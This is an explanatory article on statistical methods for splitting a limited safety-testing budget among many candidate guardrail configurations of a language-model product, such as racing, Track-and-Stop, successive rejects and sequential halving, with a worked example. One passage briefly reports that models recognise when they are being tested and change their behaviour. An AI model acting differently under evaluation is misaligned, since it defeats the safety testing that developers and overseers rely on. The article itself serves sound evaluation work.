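# Dividing a limited safety-testing budget among many candidate configurations of an AI system

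## The selection problem and its terms

Many companies that build a product on a large language model, a system that generates text in reply to a prompt, leave the model unchanged and adjust what surrounds it. A system prompt, a fixed text that the model receives before every user's message, can specify what the model should refuse. A filter, often a second and smaller model, can block a dangerous request or reply. Decoding settings such as the temperature control how random the choice of each word is. For example, when OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with the previous production model, it found significant differences in only two categories of forbidden content, and it added a safeguard around the model for one of them, sexual content.

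Each added setting multiplies the number of possible configurations. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched 48 configurations. Including or omitting each of four optional passages gave 16 versions of the system prompt, and each version could be paired with any of three filter modes. Adding a choice of three temperatures would raise the total to 144. The developer will deploy one configuration and needs tests to choose it.

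A developer with dozens of candidates has to decide how many tests to give each one, because every test costs money. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, May 2024) puts the price of running 153 models through one 805-question benchmark at almost $800, counting only the fees for commercial models and for the model that graded the answers. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, cost far more to test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a cost of $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, a little under $2 each. Human experts are a further expense. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI pays dozens of specialists in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity to attack its models before release.

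### Terms

A *configuration* is one complete candidate setup of the system prompt, filters and decoding settings around the fixed model. A *test* is one prompt run through one configuration, with the output scored by a *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model. The *harm rate* of a configuration is the probability that a test drawn from a stated distribution of prompts yields a harmful output. Its *gap* is its harm rate minus the lowest harm rate among the candidates. The *budget*, T, is the total number of tests, or their total cost, allowed across all K configurations.

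The developer can't observe a harm rate directly, only estimate it from the share of tests that the judge labelled harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for attack success rates, the share of deliberate attacks that a judge scores as successful. They show that two such figures can easily estimate different things. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 1% of the time, an attacker who samples 392 replies and needs only one to be harmful will succeed on that prompt about 98% of the time, while an attacker who samples once will succeed 1% of the time. The model is equally safe in both cases, so a comparison of configurations must use the same number of attempts per test.

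### A running example

For example, a developer might have 16 configurations and a budget of 3,200 tests. One configuration has a harm rate of 10%, one has 15%, two have 20% and twelve have 30%, but the developer does not know these rates. Rates this high are realistic only for deliberately hostile prompts. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in 3,200 tests.

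The obvious plan is an equal split, which gives each configuration 200 tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for judging how well that works. The standard error of a measured rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n tests. With 200 tests, that is 2.1 percentage points for the 10% configuration and 2.5 for the 15% one. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.3 points. The true gap of 5 points is about 1.5 times that. If the measured difference is normally distributed, it will fall below zero about 6% of the time, making the 15% configuration look safer than the 10% one.

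| Harm rate | Configurations | Gap | Tests each | Chance that one such configuration looks safer than the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | none | 200 | – |
| 15% | 1 | 5 points | 200 | about 6% |
| 20% | 2 | 10 points | 200 | about 0.2% |
| 30% | 12 | 20 points | 200 | under one in a million |

The twelve worst configurations use 2,400 of the 3,200 tests and add almost nothing to the risk of a wrong choice. If the developer cut them to 100 tests each and gave the 1,200 saved tests to the two leaders, each leader would have 800, and that risk would fall from 6% to about 0.1%. The developer does not know at the outset which twelve to cut, but 40 tests of each configuration would give a fair idea. Adaptive methods use such early results to allocate later tests. Zhou and colleagues likewise object that the equal split uses many tests on clearly weak candidates and too few on telling the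 strong ones apart.

### The bandit framing and its two versions

Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, often under the name ranking and selection. In machine learning it is called *best-arm identification* and is one of the multi-armed bandit problems, whose name comes from the example of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines are "arms" and each play is a "pull" or "sample". For the developer, an arm is a configuration, a pull is a test, and a harmless reply is the payout.

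The gambler in the classic problem wants to win money while learning which machine is best. The developer only needs to choose well at the end, because a harmful reply in the laboratory does no more damage than a harmless one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a trial on severely ill patients, where every wrong treatment does damage, with cosmetics testing, where a company can try several formulas and is judged only on the one it sells. They also proved that the tighter a method's limit on losses during testing, the weaker the best guarantee it can offer on the final choice. Standard bandit algorithms are therefore a doubtful default here, although Bubeck and colleagues found that some of them do well when the budget is small or moderate.

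Best-arm identification comes in two versions. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the developer sets the acceptable probability of error in advance, say 5%, and testing continues until the method can identify the best configuration within that limit, whatever the true harm rates are. The number of tests needed is unknown at the start. In the *fixed-budget* version, the developer sets the number of tests in advance, and the method aims to make the error probability small. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, relay a description of fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and fixed budget as a problem of how to allocate resources. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, divide a strategy into a sampling rule (what to test next),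 a stopping rule and a recommendation rule. With a fixed budget, the stopping rule is trivial because testing ends after the set number of tests.

The developer with 3,200 tests faces the fixed-budget version of the problem. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* that a fixed-budget method does not have to certify its answer. The 6% above was computable only because the example specifies the true harm rates. A real developer does not know those rates and, without further analysis, has no guaranteed figure for the chance of having picked the wrong configuration.

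The fixed-budget version needs almost no more tests than the fixed-confidence version. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a developer can convert a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one while increasing the number of tests only by logarithmic factors, which grow slowly. For fixed confidence, one algorithm is known to be optimal on every problem in the limit of very small error probabilities. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the fixed-budget version has a comparable answer. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that no single fixed-budget method can be the best on every problem with three or more arms, for a broad class of score distributions that includes yes-or-no scores.

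### Best, nearly best, or well measured

Both versions treat the choice as simply right or wrong, which is harsh when two configurations are almost equally safe. The developer may be content with any configuration whose harm rate is within some tolerance ε of the best. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2023) studies this relaxed goal, which can require far fewer tests. The number of tests needed to rule out a configuration grows roughly as one over the square of its gap, the difference between its harm rate and the best one. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of half a percentage point requires 40,000 tests, but a tolerance of two percentage points limits the number to about 2,500 per configuration.

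In the running example, a tolerance of five percentage points makes the 15% configuration an acceptable answer, and the chance of choosing an unacceptable one under the equal split drops below 0.5%. A related measure is *simple regret*, the gap of the configuration finally chosen. It averages about 0.35 percentage points under the equal split, which sounds less alarming than a 6% chance of error, though both figures describe the same situation. Whether the average is reassuring depends on how many users the product has and what the harm is.

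If the goal is instead to measure every configuration accurately, Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) show in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the best fixed division gives each configuration tests in proportion to its variance, which for a yes-or-no score is p(1 − p). Of the 3,200 tests, the 10% configuration would get about 94 and each 30% configuration about 220. This is nearly the reverse of what selection requires, because it gives many tests to candidates that nobody will deploy. Zhou and colleagues remark that learning exactly which method ranks 84th out of 100 is a waste of resources.

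In practice the goals overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an engineer who runs five evaluations over 12 configurations of a system before deployment, sees one score highest, and needs to know whether it is stable enough to ship. Finding the top configuration is selection, but deciding whether to ship it requires measuring it accurately. If the whole budget goes to selection, that configuration may get too little testing for an accurate measurement.

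### What the theory assumes

The standard guarantees rest on five assumptions, and safety testing puts every one of them under strain.

The tests are *independent*, meaning that each is a fresh draw. However, collections of hostile prompts tend to contain many rewordings of the same trick, and a second rewording gives less information than a new trick. Miller found that accounting for groups of related items tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. The same factor would raise the 6% in the running example to about 30%. The problem seems to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

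Dependence helps when it comes from running the same prompts through both configurations. If the developer then compares the scores prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, the difficulty of the prompts partly cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the 6% would fall below 2%.

In this problem, each configuration is assumed to have a *stable harm rate*, one that does not change during testing. This assumption fails when attackers learn which defence they face and adapt their prompts to it.

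The *scores are bounded*, usually between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no label formally meets this condition, but it counts a crude insult and a workable recipe for a toxin as one harm each. A scale that reflected the difference in severity might have no sensible upper limit.

One assumption is that the judge is correct. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), language models used as judges make systematic errors, and most evaluations either treat their labels as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. If a judge is better than chance and misses harms and raises false alarms at the same rates for every configuration, the measured gaps between configurations shrink but their ranking stays the same. If those rates differ between configurations, the ranking can change. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*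 (2026) show that the error from the choice of judge stays the same size as the number of test items grows, so the reported error bars become more misleading.

The final assumption is that the *test prompts resemble deployment*. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten published "harmful" prompts about political activities and found only one for which a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. A configuration that does well on such a set may mainly be good at refusing harmless questions. VentureBeat also describes models that recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. With such models, even perfectly chosen prompts would measure behaviour that users never see.

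## Theory: testing until one configuration is clearly safest

If those assumptions hold, the simplest method for the fixed-confidence version of the problem is *racing*: test all candidates in parallel and drop each one once the data show that another is safer. Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races* (1994), used it to choose among as many as 189 prediction models. With configurations in place of models, a race repeats four steps:

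1. Run a batch of prompts through every surviving configuration.
2. Update each measured harm rate and put an interval around it.
3. Find the configuration whose interval has the lowest upper end, and drop every configuration whose whole interval lies above that point.
4. Stop when one configuration is left or the tests run out.

The third step compares one candidate's best case with another's worst case. If every interval contains its candidate's true harm rate, the race never drops the safest candidate. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on whether the intervals are wide enough.

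### The Hoeffding interval

Let p be a configuration's true harm rate and p̂ the share of its n tests that the judge labelled harmful. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which gives P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × E[e^(sn(p̂ − p))] for any positive s. Because each score X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p, the average of e^(s(X − p)) is at most e^(s²/8). With n independent tests, the bound becomes e^(−snε + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument bounds errors in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

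Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a miss, and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 200 tests and δ = 5%, ε is 9.6 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval for a 10% harm rate has a half-width of 4.2 points. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it must hold for any independent, bounded scores.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

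An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the developer checks it once, at a time chosen beforehand. A race checks its intervals after every batch, and each check is another chance to miss. If the measured rate is normally distributed, the chance of at least one miss is about 19% over 10 equally spaced checks and about 42% over 200. With no limit on the number of checks, the interval is certain to miss eventually.

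A miss does not always cause a wrong decision. But if a race drops the safest configuration after a run of unlucky test results, the mistake is permanent, because the race never tests that configuration again.

Maron and Moore first present their method with the single-look interval and then point out that its confidence level is wrong. Their repair is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. A race with K configurations and L looks relies on K × L intervals. If each has a chance δ of missing, the chance that any of them misses is at most K × L × δ. To keep the total below Δ, the developer sets δ = Δ/(KL), which gives

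ε = √(ln(2KL/Δ) / 2n)

The union bound does not require independence between configurations or between looks, so it still holds when all configurations run on the same prompts. However, it makes the intervals wider than necessary, because an interval that contains the true rate at one look will probably contain it at the next. Maron and Moore call the result extremely pessimistic in *The Racing Algorithm*, a longer account of the method. They narrow the intervals slightly by keeping the lowest upper end and the highest lower end that each configuration has had so far, which is valid because all the intervals hold at once.

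The intervals widen only moderately because K and L appear inside a logarithm. With 16 configurations, 200 looks and Δ = 5%, each interval has an error allowance of about 1 in 64,000, which makes it 1.8 times as wide as a single-look interval.

### The running example

The developer with 16 configurations now wants at most a 5% chance of dropping the safest one, and checks the results after every 50 tests per configuration, up to 200 times. The logarithm is ln(2 × 16 × 200 / 0.05), or about 11.76. Two intervals separate when the measured gap g exceeds 2ε, and this takes about 23.5/g² tests of each configuration.

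Suppose the measured gaps equal the true ones. The twelve configurations with a 30% harm rate are 20 points worse than the safest and drop out of testing after 600 tests each. The two at 20% drop out after 2,400 tests each. The last two, at 10% and 15%, separate only after 9,450 tests each. The total is 7,200 + 4,800 + 18,900 = 30,900 tests.

An equal split with the same intervals would give each of the 16 configurations 9,450 tests, or 151,200 in total. A developer who knew in advance that the smallest gap was 5 points would need to check the results only once, after about 5,170 tests per configuration, or about 82,700 in total.

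Both totals are far above the developer's 3,200 tests. A race with that budget would run out of tests before dropping any configuration, because after 200 tests each, two intervals separate only if the gap exceeds 34 points, and the largest gap in the example is 20. The equal split described earlier picks the right configuration about 94% of the time with the same 3,200 tests. Without knowing the harm rates, it takes many more tests to prove that a choice is right than to pick the right configuration most of the time.

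The limit of 200 looks also means that, after 10,000 tests each, the race cannot separate configurations less than about 4.8 points apart. It then returns all the remaining configurations as indistinguishable.

In Maron and Moore's experiments, the saving depended heavily on the candidates. On a robot-control problem with 95 models, racing cut the number of model evaluations from 92,340 to 15,637 and left 6 models. On a problem about pool shots, where most models did about equally well, it cut evaluations only from 24,605 to 22,095 and left 75 models. On all six of their problems, the remaining models included the one that exhaustive testing chose.

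### Confidence sequences

A developer who does not want to fix the number of looks in advance can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that they all contain the true rate. The developer can then look at the results as often as desired and stop for any reason.

The developer can give later looks a smaller share of the error allowance. If look number j at each configuration gets 6Δ/(π²Kj²), the sum over all looks and configurations never exceeds Δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) builds its *successive elimination* algorithm on this idea. After t tests of each surviving candidate, the half-width is √(ln(cKt²/δ)/t), where δ is now the error allowed for the whole procedure and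 c is a constant above 4. The algorithm drops any candidate whose measured rate is at least two half-widths worse than the best one.

In the running example, checking the results after every 50 tests, with no preset limit on the number of checks, would raise the total from 30,900 tests to about 42,700. Most of the increase comes from the last two configurations, which would need 14,700 tests each. Some confidence sequences are narrower, including some built from the e-values discussed below with safety limits, but no sequence's width can shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n) in the long run.

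Even-Dar and colleagues also proved that the number of tests successive elimination needs follows the 1/g² rule, apart from constants and a logarithm. The rule gives 25 for each 30% configuration, 100 for each 20% one and 400 for the 15% one, so the runner-up needs more tests than the twelve worst candidates combined. If two configurations are exactly tied for best, elimination never finishes. They therefore describe a variant that stops once every remaining configuration has had enough tests to guarantee a choice within a set tolerance of the best.

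The same paper presents *Median Elimination*, which drops the worse half of the candidates each round. The number of tests it needs per candidate does not grow with the number of candidates, but this better scaling does not always mean fewer tests. For 16 configurations, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% error probability, the first round alone requires about 1.96 million tests.

### LUCB

Racing gives all survivors the same number of tests, even when only a few are obvious contenders for safest. LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds) tests only two configurations at each step. The leader is the one with the lowest measured harm rate. The challenger is the rival that could most easily turn out to be safer, because its confidence interval reaches lowest. LUCB stops when the leader's interval lies entirely below the challenger's.

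The leader is tested at every step, so its interval becomes narrow and its rivals need fewer tests to be shown less safe. With Hoeffding intervals and the same idealisation, each 30% configuration in the running example would get about 190 tests instead of 600, and the total would be about 24,000. The leader alone would need about 12,000 tests, which requires allowing about 250 looks instead of 200.

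### The least testing that any method needs

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) proves a lower bound on the expected number of tests for any method that errs with probability at most δ, whatever the true harm rates are.

Take the true rates μ and imagine an alternative set of rates λ under which a different configuration is safest. A reliable method would have to give a different answer under λ, so it must collect enough evidence to tell the two apart. The evidence from one test of configuration a is, on average, d(μₐ, λₐ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For yes-or-no scores this is

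d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

If Nₐ is the number of tests that configuration a receives, the average of the total evidence, Σ Nₐ d(μₐ, λₐ), must be at least d(δ, 1 − δ) for every such alternative. The best method divides its tests so that even the most confusing alternative yields as much evidence as possible. With wₐ as the proportion of tests given to configuration a, the result is

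expected tests ≥ T\* × d(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T\* = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ d(μₐ, λₐ)

For the running example, T\* is about 483. At δ = 5%, d(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65, so the lower bound is about 1,280 tests. The ideal division gives about 480 tests to the safest configuration, 440 to the runner-up, 70 to each 20% configuration and 18 to each 30% one.

### Track-and-Stop

The ideal proportions depend on the harm rates that the developer is trying to learn. *Track-and-Stop*, the algorithm that Garivier and Kaufmann built from their bound, therefore estimates those rates as it tests. After each test, it computes the proportions that would be ideal if the estimated rates were correct, then picks a configuration that has had less than its share of tests. Early estimates can be badly wrong, so the algorithm also tests every configuration a minimum number of times, roughly the square root of the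 total number of tests so far.

Its stopping rule compares configurations in pairs. For the leader a and a rival b, with p̂ₐᵦ as the harm rate of their pooled results, the evidence that a is safer is

Z = Nₐ d(p̂ₐ, p̂ₐᵦ) + Nᵦ d(p̂ᵦ, p̂ₐᵦ)

Testing ends when Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every rival, where t is the total number of tests so far. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that for yes-or-no scores this threshold keeps the error probability below δ under any rule for choosing the next test.

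They also proved that the expected number of tests, divided by ln(1/δ), approaches T\* as δ goes to zero. No method can do better in that limit, but a developer who accepts a 5% chance of error is far from the limit. In the running example, Track-and-Stop would stop after about 7,400 tests, almost six times the lower bound, if it divided tests in the ideal proportions from the start and the measured rates equaled the true ones.

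For years, no one had proved a bound on how many tests the original Track-and-Stop algorithm needs at an ordinary error level. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, proved the first one, for a slightly modified version and, with an extra term, for the original. Their bound includes a term of 10K⁴, where K is the number of configurations. For 16 configurations, that is 655,360 tests before adding the part that depends on δ. They regard the term as an artefact of the proof and report that Track-and-Stop has repeatedly done well in experiments at moderate error levels. A developer can rely on the algorithm's error guarantee, but the theory doesn't give a useful estimate of when it will stop.

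The stopping rule may matter more than the sampling rule. Garivier and Kaufmann also tried a plain race that drops a configuration when Z passes the threshold. In simulations with four and five arms and δ = 10%, it clearly beat a race based on separate intervals and came close to Track-and-Stop. In the running example, changing only the drop rule would cut the race from 30,900 tests to about 10,100.

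| Method | Each 30% configuration | Each 20% configuration | The 15% one | The 10% one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, Hoeffding intervals | 9,450 | 9,450 | 9,450 | 9,450 | 151,200 |
| Hoeffding race | 600 | 2,400 | 9,450 | 9,450 | 30,900 |
| LUCB, Hoeffding intervals | 190 | 990 | 7,800 | 12,050 | about 24,000 |
| Race with the pairwise rule | 250 | 800 | 2,750 | 2,750 | 10,100 |
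| Track-and-Stop, ideal proportions | 105 | 410 | 2,530 | 2,790 | about 7,400 |
| Lower bound for any method | 18 | 70 | 440 | 480 | about 1,280 |

All the proven methods in the table need more than 3,200 tests, although the lower bound does not rule out a method that needs fewer. In Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations, a much lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), still seemed cautious, though their proofs did not cover it. With that threshold, Track-and-Stop would finish the example after about 2,500 tests. A developer could reasonably use it to choose a configuration, but should not quote the 5% as a proven error rate.

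Track-and-Stop also requires a new optimisation at every step or batch. *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) describes this computation as prohibitive when informative results are rare. The paper's approximation ran 6 to 12 times faster but used 1 to 13% more samples. Computing time matters less when each test involves a long agent run or a human expert. How racing behaves at tiny harm rates is a separate problem, covered below.

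### Intervals that use the variance

Hoeffding's interval allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. A 10% harm rate has a variance of only 0.09, and a 1% rate has 0.0099. The *empirical Bernstein* interval uses the variance V measured in the data. In one standard version, for scores that span a range B, its half-width is

ε = √(2V ln(3/δ) / n) + 3B ln(3/δ) / n

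The first term is small when the scores vary little. The second term guards against the measured variance being too low, and it shrinks quickly as n grows.

The gain in the running example is slight. The last two configurations would separate after about 6,850 tests instead of 9,450, but the second term would delay the elimination of the 30% configurations from 600 tests to 950. The total would be about 30,000 tests instead of 30,900.

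At lower harm rates, empirical Bernstein intervals require far fewer tests than Hoeffding intervals. If all the rates were a tenth as high, separating 1% from 1.5% would take about 941,000 tests per configuration with Hoeffding intervals and about 74,000 with empirical Bernstein intervals. Both figures assume that the results are still checked 200 times, with larger batches of tests between checks.

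For yes-or-no labels, the pairwise rule is better still, because the harm rate determines the variance and the divergence d already accounts for it. Empirical Bernstein intervals are more useful for graded scores, such as a judge's severity rating from 0 to 1. They require a known upper limit on the score, because otherwise a few extreme cases that have not yet appeared could change the average, and the measured variance would not reflect them.

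Variance can also guide how many tests each surviving configuration gets. In *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023) divide a fixed budget among the survivors in proportion to the variance of their scores. When the variances are unknown, they use a deliberately high estimate of each, so that a configuration whose first few scores happen to be similar still gets enough tests. Their proofs assume that scores are normally distributed, and yes-or-no labels don't meet that assumption.

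### The same prompts for every configuration

The gain from comparing two configurations prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, comes from the last term in the variance of a difference:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

For harm rates of 10% and 15% and a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, pairing cuts this variance from 0.218 to 0.110.

The developer also has to use an interval that benefits from pairing. A Hoeffding race gains nothing from it, because a difference between two yes-or-no scores runs from −1 to 1. That is twice the range of a single score, which exactly cancels the advantage of needing one interval instead of two. With an empirical Bernstein interval, the last two configurations in the running example would separate after about 3,950 shared prompts instead of 6,850, even after an allowance for all 120 pairs of configurations.

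In experiments the savings were sometimes much larger. Maron and Moore tried pairing, which statisticians call *blocking*, in a version of their race that assumes normally distributed errors. On the robot-control problem, pairing improved the savings over exhaustive testing from about 6 times fewer evaluations to 50 times fewer. On a protein problem, it raised the factor from 2.3 to 106, but the chosen model's shortfall from the best also grew, from 0.016 to 0.05 standard deviations of the output. This version of the race has no formal proof of correctness, and Maron and Moore warn that it sometimes discards good models early.

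F-Race, a method for tuning optimisation software, and irace, a package that grew out of it, work in the same way. Each problem instance is a block on which all surviving configurations run. A statistical test compares the configurations' ranks or paired results across the blocks so far, and the race drops configurations that are significantly worse. Neither method divides its allowed error probability among the repeated tests as a Hoeffding race does, so a 5% significance level in irace does not mean a 5% chance of dropping the best configuration.

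Pairing has limits:

- It is invalid when attackers write their prompts against one particular configuration. That configuration will look worse than the others on those prompts, even if an equal effort against the others would have succeeded just as often.
- In a conversation of several turns, only the opening message can be the same. Later messages depend on what the configuration replied.
- If two configurations fail on different prompts, their scores are negatively correlated and pairing adds noise.
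- A fixed collection of prompts supports conclusions only about that collection. Maron and Moore define a model's true error as its average over the available test points, and a developer who runs the same 500 prompts again and again has the same kind of guarantee. It does not extend to the prompts that users will send.

Pairing also partly conflicts with LUCB and Track-and-Stop. These methods save tests by running more of them on some configurations than on others, but a paired comparison can use only the prompts that both configurations were tested on.

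### One reply for every filter threshold

Many output filters give each finished reply a risk score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Because the threshold doesn't affect what the model writes, a developer can generate a reply once with the filter off, store it with its risk score and the judge's label, and work out the result for any threshold. The user would have received a harmful reply if the judge labelled the stored reply harmful and its score was below the threshold.

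For example, if all three of Abdulkadir's filter modes acted only on the finished reply, Abdulkadir could score all 48 configurations with 16 generations per test prompt, one for each system prompt.

The statistical bounds also improve, because for one system prompt the harm rate as a function of the threshold behaves like a cumulative distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives a band of half-width √(ln(2/δ)/2n) that covers every threshold at once. The union bound only has to count the system prompts, so a developer could compare a thousand thresholds with the same number of samples as one.

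However, the developer cannot choose among the thresholds by harm rate alone. A stricter threshold blocks everything a looser one blocks, so the strictest filter always has the lowest harm rate or ties for it. The developer also needs a limit on how many harmless replies the filter may block, and has to measure how many it blocks on ordinary prompts.

Rescoring is valid only if the stored reply is the one the configuration would have produced. A different system prompt or temperature changes the reply, so it needs new generations, as does a filter that asks the model to try again after a block. If a filter cuts off a reply while the user is reading it, the judge has to label the part the user would have seen. Rescoring also fails when a block changes what happens next, as when an attacker sees the refusal and rewords the request.

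## Theory: choosing with a fixed number of tests

None of the methods with a proven error limit could finish the running example within 3,200 tests. A developer who has only that many can instead use a fixed-budget method, which schedules all the tests in advance and drops candidates at set points, whether or not the data prove them worse. The two standard algorithms are successive rejects and sequential halving.

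### Successive rejects

Jean-Yves Audibert, Sébastien Bubeck and Rémi Munos introduced successive rejects in 2010. It drops one configuration at a time:

1. Test all remaining configurations equally until each reaches its scheduled total.
2. Drop the configuration with the highest measured harm rate, counting all its tests so far.
3. When two are left, divide the remaining tests equally between them and choose the one with the lower measured rate.

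When j configurations remain, each must have had T/(jL) tests in total before the next one drops out, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). For 16 configurations, L is about 2.88. In the running example, the first configuration drops out after 69 tests, the last one before the final drops out after 370, and each finalist gets about 555. If the measured rates are normally distributed, the 15% configuration wrongly beats the 10% one in the final about 0.6% of the time, compared with about 6% under the equal split.

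The schedule requires the developer to pause 14 times, each time scoring all outputs and dropping a candidate. This is easy with an automated judge but awkward when people write the prompts or label the replies.

### Sequential halving

Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh published sequential halving in 2013. The developer divides the budget into log₂ K equal rounds, tests all remaining candidates equally within each round, and keeps the better half. Because it halves the field each time, this method needs far fewer pauses.

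Sixteen configurations take four rounds of 800 tests each. Each configuration gets 50 tests in the first round, each of the 8 survivors gets 100 in the second, each of the last 4 gets 200 in the third, and the two finalists get 400 each. If the finalists are the 10% and 15% configurations, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 percentage points and the wrong one wins about 1.6% of the time.

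The best configuration can also drop out earlier, but this is unlikely. It leaves in the first round only if it looks worse than eight others after 50 tests, which happens roughly 0.03% of the time. The third round adds a risk of about 0.2%. In about one run in six, however, a 20% configuration takes the runner-up's place in the final, and the best one then wins almost every time. The total chance of a wrong choice is about 1.5%.

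These figures assume that each round counts only its own tests, as in the original analysis. If the developer adds up all the tests a configuration has had, each finalist has 750 and the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 0.2%. The published proof does not cover this version, because configurations survive a round partly through luck, and pooling keeps their lucky results in later totals. In the running example, the benefit of the extra data far outweighs the effect of this luck.

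| Method | Tests behind each finalist's measured rate | Chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 200 | about 6% |
| Halving, each round scored alone | 400 | about 1.5% |
| Successive rejects | 555 | about 0.6% |
| Halving, all tests pooled | 750 | about 0.2% |

Halving also suits prompt-by-prompt comparison, because all survivors get the same number of tests in a round. If the finalists' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this comparison cuts the risk of error in the final from 1.6% to about 0.13%, even without pooling results across rounds.

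Both algorithms drop configurations at scheduled points, however clear the results are. Even if one configuration fails almost every test, successive rejects keeps it until the scheduled point. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) present Continuous Rejects in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*. This algorithm can drop a configuration at any time if the measured gaps are large enough, and they prove that it has better guarantees than successive rejects.

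### The hardness measure H₂

The guarantees for both algorithms depend on a single number that summarises how hard the problem is. Order the configurations from safest to least safe, and let Δⱼ be the gap of the one in position j. Then

H₂ = the largest value of j/Δⱼ², for j from 2 to K

In the running example, the runner-up gives 2/0.05² = 800. The fourth configuration gives 4/0.1² = 400 and the sixteenth gives 16/0.2² = 400. H₂ is the largest of these values, 800.

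The reason for dividing j by the squared gap is easiest to see in successive rejects. Suppose j configurations remain, including the best. At least one of the others ranks in position j or lower overall, so its gap is at least Δⱼ. The best configuration is eliminated only if it scores worse than all the others, including that one. With n tests each, the chance of this is at most e^(−nΔⱼ²) by Hoeffding's inequality. The schedule sets n = T/(jL), so the bound becomes e^(−(T/L)/(j/Δⱼ²)), which is weakest in the phase with the largest j/Δⱼ².

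Adding up the risks over all phases gives a bound on the total error. In the slightly looser form that Carpentier and Locatelli relay in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, it is

error ≤ (K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − K) / (H₂ ln(2K)))

The published bound for sequential halving is

error ≤ 3 log₂ K × exp(−T / (8 H₂ log₂ K))

Its proof bounds the chance that the best configuration drops out in a round with m survivors. This happens only if at least half of the survivors look safer than the best. Even if that half includes the quarter that are truly safest, at least a third of the remaining survivors must also look safer than the best, although each has a gap at least as large as the Δ at position m/4. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a third of them do so is at most three times the largest chance for any one of them. This gives the factor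 of 3 in the bound, and summing over the rounds gives the factor of log₂ K.

### A good method with an empty guarantee

With 3,200 tests, the halving bound is 12 × e^(−3,200/25,600), or about 10.6. Since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. The bound falls to 5% only at about 140,000 tests. The bound for successive rejects is higher at 3,200 tests, about 38, but it falls faster and reaches 5% at about 21,600 tests.

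Yet halving picks the wrong configuration in only about 1.5% of runs. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For the final between the 10% and 15% configurations, with 400 tests each, it gives an upper bound of 37% on the probability of choosing the wrong one. The normal approximation, which uses the actual variances, gives a probability of 1.6%.

The bound is also loose because it has to cover every problem with the same H₂. In one such problem, the gaps rise from 5 points for the runner-up to 14 points for the worst candidate, so j/Δⱼ² = 800 at every position. The running example is easier because twelve of its candidates are 20 points worse than the best. The proof also adds up the risks of all the rounds as if each round were as risky as the worst one.

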